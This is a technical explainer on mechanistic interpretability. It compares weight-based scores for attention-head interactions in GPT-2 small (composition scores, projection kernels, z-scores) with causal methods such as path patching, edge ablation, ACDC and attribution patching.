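# Predicting which attention heads interact: scores from the weights versus causal interventions

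## How one attention head can affect another

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, predicts the next. It computes these predictions through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Much of the research on attention heads uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

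Attention heads often work in chains, where a head in an early layer copies information to some position and a head in a later layer behaves differently because the information is there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms that a trained network runs, want to know which pairs of heads interact in this way. They can multiply the two heads' weight matrices and measure the size of the result, which requires no input text. They can also run the model on a prompt, alter what the earlier head sends to the later one, and measure how much the output changes. The two methods sometimes pick out different pairs because of how a transformer passes information between its parts.

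### The residual stream

The model keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers use to communicate. In GPT-2, the vector starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Each head and each MLP then adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

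The input to any head is an exact sum because every part of the model only adds its output. A head in layer 8, for example, receives the two embeddings plus the output of every head and MLP in layers 0 to 7. Each of these is a separate term, so it makes sense to ask how much of the sum came from a particular earlier head. The earlier head in such a pair is the sender, and the later head is the receiver.

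Two heads can add to the same vector without interacting. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a subspace of at most 64 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and each of its inputs reads from a subspace of at most 64. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the sender can therefore easily write to directions the receiver does not read, and then the receiver computes the same thing with or without the sender. What the sender writes stays available to all later layers unless another component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and MLP neurons do this by reading a direction and writing back its negative.

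### What a head computes

A head has four weight matrices. At each position it multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by three of them to get three shorter vectors: a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives an attention score. A softmax turns the scores for all positions up to $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights, $A_{ij}$, are the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$:

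$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

Position $i$ is the destination and $j$ the source. When $A_{ij}$ is large, people say that the head at $i$ "attends to" $j$.

The four matrices enter this formula only as two products. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, takes a destination vector and a source vector and returns a score. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, turns a source vector into what the head writes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) gives the usual interpretation that the QK matrix captures where information comes from and the OV matrix captures what information moves. Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small but have rank at most 64.

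The OV half of the computation is much simpler than the QK half. Elhage and colleagues suggest, as a thought experiment, running an attention-only model (a transformer without MLPs) once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the model's nonlinearity is in how it computes the patterns.

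### The three inputs of a receiver

Suppose a sender adds a vector $s_i$ to the residual stream at each position $i$, and let $u_i$ stand for everything else there, so that $x_i = u_i + s_i$. The receiver's attention score from $i$ to $j$ then splits into four terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + s_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, s_j + s_i^\top W_{QK}\, s_j$$

The first term does not involve the sender. In the second, the sender's output at the destination changes the receiver's query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third, the sender's output at the source changes the key, which they call K-composition. The last term involves the sender's output at both positions. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that the two one-sided channels bound this term, and so does not count it as a separate channel. V-composition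 is not part of the attention score. The receiver writes $W_{OV}(u_j + s_j)$ when it attends to $j$, so the sender's output at the source changes what the receiver writes.

The sender's output is its own OV matrix applied to whatever it attended to, so each kind of composition depends on a product of one receiver matrix with the sender's OV matrix:

| | What changes in the receiver | Where the sender must write | Matrix product |
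|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the query, hence the attention pattern | destination position | $(W_{QK}^{\text{receiver}})^\top W_{OV}^{\text{sender}}$ |
| K-composition | the key, hence the attention pattern | source position | $W_{QK}^{\text{receiver}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{sender}}$ |
| V-composition | the information the head moves | source position | $W_{OV}^{\text{receiver}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{sender}}$ |

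The composition score, the oldest way of predicting interactions from weights, measures the size of these products relative to the sizes of the matrices being multiplied.

In V-composition, the receiving head moves information that the sending head has already moved, so the pair acts like one extra head, a "virtual attention head" whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. Q- and K-composed pairs don't act like a single head in this way, because the sender's contribution passes through the receiver's softmax along with everything else in the attention score.

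The algebra above leaves out layer normalisation. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector before each read, by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the sender's term reaches the receiver multiplied by a number that varies from prompt to prompt. The algebra also covers only the direct route, but a sender can affect a receiver through an MLP or a third head in between.

### Connections a model could use and connections it does use

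Asking whether one head affects another involves two questions. The first is whether the weights make it possible. The weights are the same for every text, so the matrix products in the table are too. A sender with a large K-composition product can directly change the receiver's keys, while one with a product of zero can't do so on any prompt.

The second question is whether it does so on a given prompt, and whether this matters for the answer. Both depend on facts the product does not contain: where the sender attends, what it picks up there, whether the receiver's query responds to the altered key, and whether the rest of the model uses the receiver's output. Wang distinguishes the channels that the weights permit from the information that passes through them on a particular set of inputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that analyzing weights can reveal global properties of a model without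 any input, while findings from prompts depend on the prompts.

Saying that a receiver "uses" a sender's output can mean that the output makes up a large part of what the receiver reads, or that the model's answer depends on it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which presents a method for tracing contributions through a model without intervening, warns that a component can contribute much and still be causally unnecessary. Path patching tests whether the answer depends on the sender's output by replacing the sender's contribution along a chosen route with its value from another prompt.

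Most comparisons between the two approaches rely on two circuits. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out some behaviour.

### The induction circuit

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer attention-only models. They also found that the heads work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the heads cannot be relying on which words usually follow which.

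A single head cannot easily do this alone, because the thing to match (A) sits one position before the thing to copy (B). The usual solution takes two heads:

1. A previous-token head, at the position of B, attends one token back and writes information about A into the residual stream there.
2. The induction head, at the second A, builds its query from the embedding of A.
3. The key at B now carries the information that the token before it was A. Query and key match, and the induction head attends to B.
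4. Its OV matrix copies B, which raises B's logit.

Step 3 is K-composition. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small, with head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) as the previous-token head and head 5.5 as the induction head.

Induction heads can also use Q-composition instead of K-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a design in which a duplicate-token head at the second A attends to the first A and writes its position into the residual stream, and the induction head uses that position in its query. This requires position embeddings in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has and many newer models lack. In the K-composition design, the query in an ordinary left-to-right model needs no input from an earlier head, because the current token is visible and its embedding is enough. In masked diffusion models,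 which fill in blanked-out tokens, the destination holds only a mask, and *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) shows that a layer-0 head helps build both the query and the key.

The induction circuit also shows that a connection between two heads can have no effect on some texts. The previous-token head attends one step back on any text, so it always writes into the induction head's keys. If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches the query. The induction head then attends to the first token of the text and, in Elhage and colleagues' description, does nothing, although the weights are the same as when the token has occurred before.

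### The indirect object circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how the model does it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference (right minus wrong) was 3.56.

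Their account uses 26 heads in seven classes. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the repeated name ("John"), IO is the other name ("Mary"), and END is the last token ("to").

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 | copies information about "John" one step forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
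| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 | gives the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | names | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | takes over if the name movers fail |

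At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first one. Induction heads find the first mention indirectly, by attending to "went", the word after it, where previous-token heads have already written information about "John". In this circuit, the induction heads' output indicates that the name is a repeat and points to where "John" first appeared, rather than predicting "went" again. The researchers left open how the heads encode this pointer.

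The S-inhibition heads, at "to", attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. Their output makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. This chain includes all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the induction heads change the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads change the name-mover heads' queries.

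Backup heads especially complicate the distinction between possible and used connections. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The routes through those heads were already in the weights before the knockout.

The table is a provisional, incomplete account of the task. With every other head knocked out, the 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. The labels also depend on the test used. Wang and colleagues described three of the heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) only as "fuzzy", because their attention spreads over several tokens. When Yamagiwa and colleagues rescored the duplicate-token heads, they replaced 0.10 with 0.5, and they also labelled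 further heads outside the original 26 as induction or previous-token heads. Whether a method "recovers the IOI circuit" therefore depends a little on whose list of heads is used.

### How many pairs there are to check

Heads in the same layer read the same input, so a sender must be in an earlier layer than its receiver. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small form 66 such pairs of layers, and each has 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, which makes 9,504 ordered pairs. An edge is one possible connection from a sender to the query, key or value input of a receiver, so there are three edges per pair and 28,512 in total. These are most of the 32,491 edges that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts in the whole model, including those to and from MLPs, embeddings and logits.

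An intervention can also alter a connection at one token position and leave it unchanged at the others. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every part of the model a separate copy at each position, and the graph for prompts built like the Mary and John sentence grows to about 593,000 edges on average. For Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the graph has nearly 26 million edges. A head applies the same weight matrices at every position, so the edge from 4.11 to the keys of 5.5 gets only one weight score, although the IOI circuit needs that edge only at "went".

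## Scoring a pair of heads from the weights

Scoring the edge from head 4.11 to the keys of head 5.5 requires the OV matrix of 4.11 and the QK matrix of 5.5. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues combines these into a single number, and later researchers have modified it to correct particular faults.

### The composition score step by step

1. Take the sender's OV matrix, $W$, which is the same for all three kinds of composition.
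2. Choose the receiver's matrix, $R$. For K-composition it is the QK matrix, for Q-composition the transposed QK matrix, and for V-composition the OV matrix.
3. Multiply them to get $RW$.
4. Take the Frobenius norm of $RW$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
5. Divide by the Frobenius norms of $R$ and $W$.

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Omitting the transpose from the Q-composition calculation gives the K-composition score, which looks plausible but is for the wrong input. The mistake is easy to make because common software such as the TransformerLens library stores vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product. Wang's code guards against it by checking each head's matrices against the library's own.

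Yamagiwa and colleagues give a simple interpretation of the Frobenius norm. If the inputs to a matrix vary equally in every direction, with variance one, the squared norm equals the average squared length of the outputs. The numerator of the score therefore measures how much comes out of the receiver's matrix when such inputs go into the sender's. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices removes overall scale, so doubling every weight in a head's OV matrix does not change the score. The norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, so the score stays between 0 and 1. Real residual stream vectors do not vary equally in every direction, which is one reason a score can overstate or understate an effect.

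### The score as an average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one components. Each component takes the part of the input that lies along its input direction, multiplies it by its singular value, and writes the result along its output direction. An OV or QK matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 components.

Let $\theta_{k\ell}$ be the angle between the receiver's $k$-th input direction and the sender's $\ell$-th output direction. In the product $RW$, this pair of directions contributes a term equal to the receiver's singular value times the sender's singular value times $\cos\theta_{k\ell}$. Squaring these terms, adding them up and dividing by the two squared norms gives

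$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the receiver's total squared weight that lies in direction $k$ (its squared singular value divided by the sum of them all), and $q_\ell$ is the same share for the sender. Each set of shares adds up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines.

For example, suppose each head has only two directions, one with 90% of the squared weight and one with 10%. If the strong directions coincide and so do the weak ones, the squared score is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If each head's strong direction coincides with the other's weak one, the two heads still use the same plane, but the squared score is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

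The formula also shows why high scores are rare. A score of 1 requires each matrix to have a single component and the two directions to coincide. Two heads that use the same 64 dimensions, with equal singular values throughout, score only 0.125 (the square root of 1/64). A score of 0.125 can therefore mean complete overlap between heads that spread their weight evenly, or partial overlap between heads that concentrate it.

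### The chance level

Two unrelated heads get a score above zero because random directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. To estimate this baseline, Wang keeps both heads' singular values and rotates one head's directions at random. The squared components of a unit vector along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$. The same is true of any weighted average of these squared cosines. In GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, the mean squared score is therefore 1/768, which gives a root-mean-square score of about 0.036.

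Elhage and colleagues corrected for chance by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In their two-layer model, most pairs of heads scored well below that average. The subtraction doesn't account for the spread of scores around the average, which differs from pair to pair. The spread is small if both heads distribute their weight over many directions, and large if they concentrate it in a few.

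### Scoring one component at a time

Earlier experiments had shown that certain pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interact. *Talking Heads* found that these pairs did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. It therefore split one head's matrix into its components and scored each component against the other head's whole matrix.

The formula above suggests why this helps. The sender's squared score is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by the shares $q_\ell$. Suppose a component has 2% of the sender's squared weight and scores 0.2 against the receiver, more than five times the chance level. It adds only $0.02 \times 0.04 = 0.0008$ to the pair's squared score, less than the 0.0013 expected by chance, so the other 63 components easily hide it.

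The clearest case in *Talking Heads* is 8.6.2, a component of head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit. Its score with the name-mover head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the 64 components of 8.6. The largest of 64 normally distributed scores would usually be two to three standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best of 64 does not by itself explain the result. For V-composition, the researchers found two such components in the duplicate-token head 3.0. They did not find an equally small channel for K-composition, which induction heads usually rely on.

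Once a component is known to matter, the method can also rank all the other heads by their scores with it, to find which use the same channel. But splitting every sender in GPT-2 small into components gives about 1.8 million scores instead of 28,512, so many more will be high by chance.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the weights $p_k$ and $q_\ell$. They argue that one strong direction shared by two heads can raise the composition score more than a broad overlap between the heads' subspaces. They also found that in GPT-2 small, the norms of the matrices still affect the score even though it is divided by them. The norms of QK matrices fall with depth while those of OV matrices rise, and V-composition scores tend to be lower where the denominator is larger (a rank correlation of −0.386).

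Their alternative, the projection kernel, discards singular values and compares only subspaces. For K-composition, it compares the 64-dimensional subspace that the sender's output matrix can write to with the 64-dimensional subspace that the receiver's key matrix reads. The calculation finds the unit vector in each subspace that makes the smallest angle with the other, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on until it has 64 angles. The kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

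$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The kernel ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they are the same. If both subspaces are built from one set of perpendicular axes, it equals the number of axes they share. In the example with two directions per head, the kernel is 2 in both cases, while the squared composition scores are 0.82 and 0.18. Random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average kernel of $64^2/768 \approx 5.33$, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 according to Yamagiwa and colleagues' variance formula.

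The kernel and the composition score rank pairs similarly overall, but not among the strongest pairs. Across all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, their rank correlation is between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on the kind of composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation is −0.25 for Q-composition, −0.11 for K-composition and 0.19 for V-composition. Since researchers mostly use these scores to pick a few top pairs, the choice of score largely determines which pairs they look at.

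### A z-score for every pair

Wang keeps the composition score, renames it the coupling coefficient, and applies it to every part of the model that reads from or writes to the residual stream, including MLP neurons and embeddings. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, so between two neurons the score is just the absolute cosine of an angle. The fault Wang wants to correct is the missing measure of spread. Under random rotation, the variance of the squared score has an exact formula:

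$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The sum $\sum_k p_k^2$ measures how concentrated the receiver's weight is. It equals 1 if all the weight lies in one direction and 1/64 if it is spread evenly across 64 directions.

A high z-score means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the connection may still be weak. In Wang's example, heads 4.7 and 8.10 have a z-score of 15.7, while two perpendicular heads with the same singular values would have −36. These figures imply a composition score of about 0.043 for 4.7 and 8.10, against a chance level of 0.036.

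Most pairs of heads in trained models are far from chance. This table gives the share of pairs with a z-score of at least 2, then the share at −2 or lower:

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
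| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

The Pythia models are an open family with published training checkpoints. In two of them, Wang found that 61–84% of K- and Q-composition pairs scored above chance after a thousand training steps and none scored below. Pairs below chance became common only later, so the models learn these low scores during training. Wang leaves open why they are so common in V-composition.

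Nearly half the edges in GPT-2 small score above chance, so Wang selects edges by comparing each score with the median for edges of the same kind whose heads are the same number of layers apart. Spread is measured by the typical distance from that median. A correction for multiple testing then aims to keep false positives to 5% of the edges selected, which leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 edges. Using the mean and standard deviation instead drops 61% of the selected edges, because the strongest edges inflate the estimate of spread up to fivefold.

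This procedure assumes that real connections are rare among the edges in each group, which is debatable when so many pairs are above chance. The selected edges are those unusual for their group, so an edge that isn't selected may still carry information.

### Whether singular values should count

Wang argues for keeping the singular values that the projection kernel discards. Each key direction of a QK matrix is paired with a query direction, and the singular value measures how strongly the attention score responds when both are present. If it is close to zero, changing the key along that direction hardly affects attention. The kernel uses only the key matrix, so it gives that direction the same weight as any other.

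The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that signals are equally large along all directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that, in real text, the residual stream is much larger along some directions than others. A large signal along a weak direction can matter more than a small signal along a strong one. Neither score includes the size of the signal, which depends on the text.

*Talking Heads* provides some evidence for Wang's side. The components it identifies as channels in the indirect object circuit include 8.6.2, 8.10.1, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, each among the three largest of its head's 64 components. The method does not favor large components, because a component's own singular value cancels out of its score. But these are only a few components from one circuit. The tests in the other two papers do not settle the question either. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked how well each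 score ranks heads from the indirect object circuit, and acknowledge that the composition score may pick up interactions the circuit does not include. Wang tested groups of heads by ablation but did not compare the two scores.

### What the calculation costs

Multiplying two 768 by 768 matrices takes about 450 million multiplications, and doing this for every pair of heads and every kind of composition takes about $10^{13}$. A rearrangement avoids nearly all of this work. For K-composition, writing the OV and QK matrices as products of their factors gives

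$$\|RW\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(X^\top (W_Q W_Q^\top)\, X\, (W_V W_V^\top)\right), \qquad X = W_K W_O$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the receiver and $W_V$ and $W_O$ to the sender. All the matrices in the trace are 64 by 64, and the result is exact.

With this method, Wang scores all 28,512 edges between heads in GPT-2 small in 0.1 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Scoring the whole map of 633 million pairs, almost all between neurons, takes 15 seconds. For Pythia-6.9B, the whole map has 134 billion pairs and takes 11 minutes.

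A similar shortcut caused an error in the original work. Moving the last factor of a matrix product to the front preserves the trace and eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. Elhage and colleagues had a software library that applied the rule to the Frobenius norm anyway, which made one diagram of composition scores wrong. The corrected diagram shows more composition between heads than the published one, though K-composition with the previous-token head remains important. Wang's rearrangement is valid because it applies the rule to a trace.

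### Where the score is hard to define

Layer normalisation in GPT-2 subtracts the residual stream vector's mean, divides the vector by a number that varies from prompt to prompt, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The subtraction and the learned factors are the same for all texts, so researchers can multiply them into the weights in advance without changing what the model computes. This does change the matrices, and Yamagiwa and colleagues report that composition scores change substantially after this kind of preprocessing. Wang scores the preprocessed weights, which are closer to what the receiver reads, while Yamagiwa and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their main calculation. The remaining division scales everything a receiver reads at a position by the same number, so it does not change how senders rank for that receiver.

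The projection kernel also has this problem. Rotating the residual stream leaves both scores unchanged, but stretching it along some coordinates, as the learned factors do, can change both.

Rotary position embeddings, which the Pythia models and many newer ones use, also complicate scores that involve the QK matrix. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ uses $W_Q^\top P_{i-j} W_K$, where $P_{i-j}$ is a rotation set by the distance between them. Each distance therefore has its own QK matrix. Wang scores Pythia's heads with $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is correct only at a distance of zero, so a K- or Q-composition score could be different for a receiver that attends one token back. V-composition scores are unaffected because they don't use the QK matrix. The projection kernel is also unaffected, since the rotation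 happens inside the head's 64 dimensions and doesn't change the subspace the head reads.

Shared weights affect the kernel more. In grouped-query attention, a common way to make models run faster, several heads use the same key and value matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran into this with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They could repeat the shared matrices for each head, but then they got many ties. For K-composition, two receivers with the same key matrix always have the same kernel with any given sender. The composition score can still give them different values because it also includes their query matrices, but part of what it measures is now shared by the whole group of heads.

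## Testing a pair of heads by path patching and edge ablation

Every later head and MLP can read the output of head 8.6, so overwriting that output on an actual prompt would alter many edges at once, not just the edge to the queries of head 9.9 that we want to test.

### The path patching procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to change one edge and leave the others alone. It needs an original prompt and a counterfactual prompt. Their counterfactuals keep the sentence template but use three unrelated names ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to"), so no name repeats and neither earlier name is the right answer. For the edge from 8.6 to the queries of 9.9, the steps are:

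1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt, and again store every head's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt a second time, with 8.6's output replaced by its value from step 1 and every other head held at its value from step 2. The MLPs and layer normalisation compute as usual.
4. During this run, record the query that 9.9 would compute from its altered input.
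5. Run the original prompt once more with a single change: 9.9 uses the recorded query. Everything after 9.9 now responds to its new attention pattern.

The effect is the logit difference in step 5 minus the logit difference in step 2, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. If it is clearly negative, the edge helps the model give the right answer. The same steps work for keys and values, for several receivers at once, or for the final state of the residual stream. Using the final state as the receiver gives the sender's direct effect on the logits.

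Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks routes through them. Otherwise, a sender in layer 5 could also affect head 9.9 by changing the output of a head in layer 7. The MLPs are recomputed, so routes through them count towards the edge. A sender in layer 2 and a receiver in layer 5 have three MLPs between them, in layers 2, 3 and 4. The sender's signal can pass through any combination of these, including none, which makes eight routes. Path patching measures the combined effect of all eight, while the composition score covers only the route that goes through no MLP.

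Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single edges to sets of routes. The researcher lists the routes that supposedly matter for a behaviour. The model then receives the original prompt along those routes and the counterfactual prompt along all the others. If the list is complete, the output should hardly change. They score the list by

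$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unlisted routes carry the counterfactual}}{\text{average change when every route carries it}}$$

A score of 100% means the listed routes reproduce the model's behaviour on every example, and a bad list can score below zero. Testing a list this way shows whether the listed connections are enough for the behaviour, while patching a single edge shows whether the model depends on that edge when everything else is intact.

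### Edge ablation and its three replacement values

Edge ablation is simpler than path patching. If a receiver reads the vector $x$ and the sender contributed $s$ to it, the researcher replaces $s$ with $s'$, so that the receiver gets $x - s + s'$ in only its query, key or value input. The researcher edits no other input, so the MLPs between the two heads still get the original $s$. Edge ablation therefore tests only the direct route and corresponds more closely to a weight score than path patching does. The result depends heavily on the choice of $s'$.

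- With zero ablation, $s'$ is zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They suggest that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and deleting the head deletes the constant too.
- With mean ablation, $s'$ is the sender's average output over a set of prompts. This keeps whatever is common to the set and removes what varies. An average over sentences like the one about Mary and John would keep the fact that a name repeats, because one always does. Wang and colleagues therefore average over sentences with three different names, separately for each template.
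- With resampling, $s'$ is the sender's output on another prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this option. They cite an earlier argument that zeros and means push the model too far from any state it could really be in.

Zero ablation and resampling can give very different results for the same sender. Suppose the sender writes along one direction, with strength $a$ on the original prompt and $b$ on the counterfactual, and each unit adds $\beta$ to the logit difference. Zeroing the sender changes the logit difference by $-\beta a$, while replacing its output with the counterfactual value changes it by $\beta(b-a)$. If the sender writes with strength 5 on both prompts, zero ablation changes the logit difference by $-5\beta$ and resampling has no effect. If it writes with strength 0 on the original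 and 3 on the counterfactual, zero ablation has no effect and resampling changes the logit difference by $3\beta$. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in models whose parts contribute additively, neither effect limits the size of the other.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use this disagreement to separate parts of a model that carry information the task needs from parts whose removal merely degrades the computation. They compare the results of replacing and zeroing the same part. On a factual recall task, this comparison identified an early layer in both GPT-2 small and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that standard importance measures underestimate.

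### Searching every edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the edge-by-edge search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with all the model's edges and works backwards from the output. At each receiver, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value each carries with its value on a counterfactual prompt. After each replacement, it measures the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original model's, which is zero if the predictions match and grows as they move apart. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays replaced for the rest of the search. Otherwise, the algorithm restores it.

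In one test, GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where it favours two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The algorithm tests each edge with earlier removals in place, so the result can depend on the order of testing. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, the algorithm removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works. The second edge is then essential, so it stays. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their experiments.

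The search is also slow. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, ACDC needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from a gradient. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the method for whole activations, and Syed and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply it to edges. Let $g$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input, computed on the original prompt. It gives the rate at which the metric changes as that input changes, so the estimated effect of replacing $s$ with $s'$ is

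$$\text{effect} \approx (s' - s) \cdot g$$

A single backward pass gives $g$ for every receiver, and two forward passes give $s$ and $s'$ for every sender. Computing the estimate from these values requires no further passes. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much computation as this method.

| Method | Passes per pair of prompts, GPT-2 small |
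|---|---|
| Path patching, all 28,512 edges between heads | 2 to store outputs, 132 for step 3 (one per possible sender), 28,512 for step 5 |
| ACDC, all edges | 2 to store outputs, up to 32,491 for the tests |
| Attribution patching, all edges | 2 forward, 1 backward |

The estimate assumes that the metric changes in a straight line between $s$ and $s'$, which is often untrue for attention. Suppose a receiver attends to two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 6 higher than the second's, so the first gets 99.8% of the attention. If a patch shifts the difference to −2, the first token's share falls to 12%. But the gradient at the starting point is close to zero, so it predicts a fall of only two percentage points. A technique called integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points, the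 predicted fall in this example is 89 percentage points, against a true 88. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, this makes the circuits that the method finds more faithful to the model. Each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

Nanda found the plain estimate decent for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates to check by actual patching. A missed edge, as in the attention example above, does more harm here than a false alarm, because nobody goes on to check it.

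### Ablating the wrong numbers

An ablation can also fail because the code removes the wrong numbers. GPT-2's attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one list of 768, then multiplies the list by an output matrix that mixes them into 768 new numbers. Setting the first 64 of these new numbers to zero removes part of the combined output of all 12 heads, rather than the output of head 0. To remove head 0, the code has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication.

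Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect. Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both ways on a task where the model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the correlation was 0.001. Path patching and edge ablation also use one head's separate contribution, so the same mistake would make their results wrong too.

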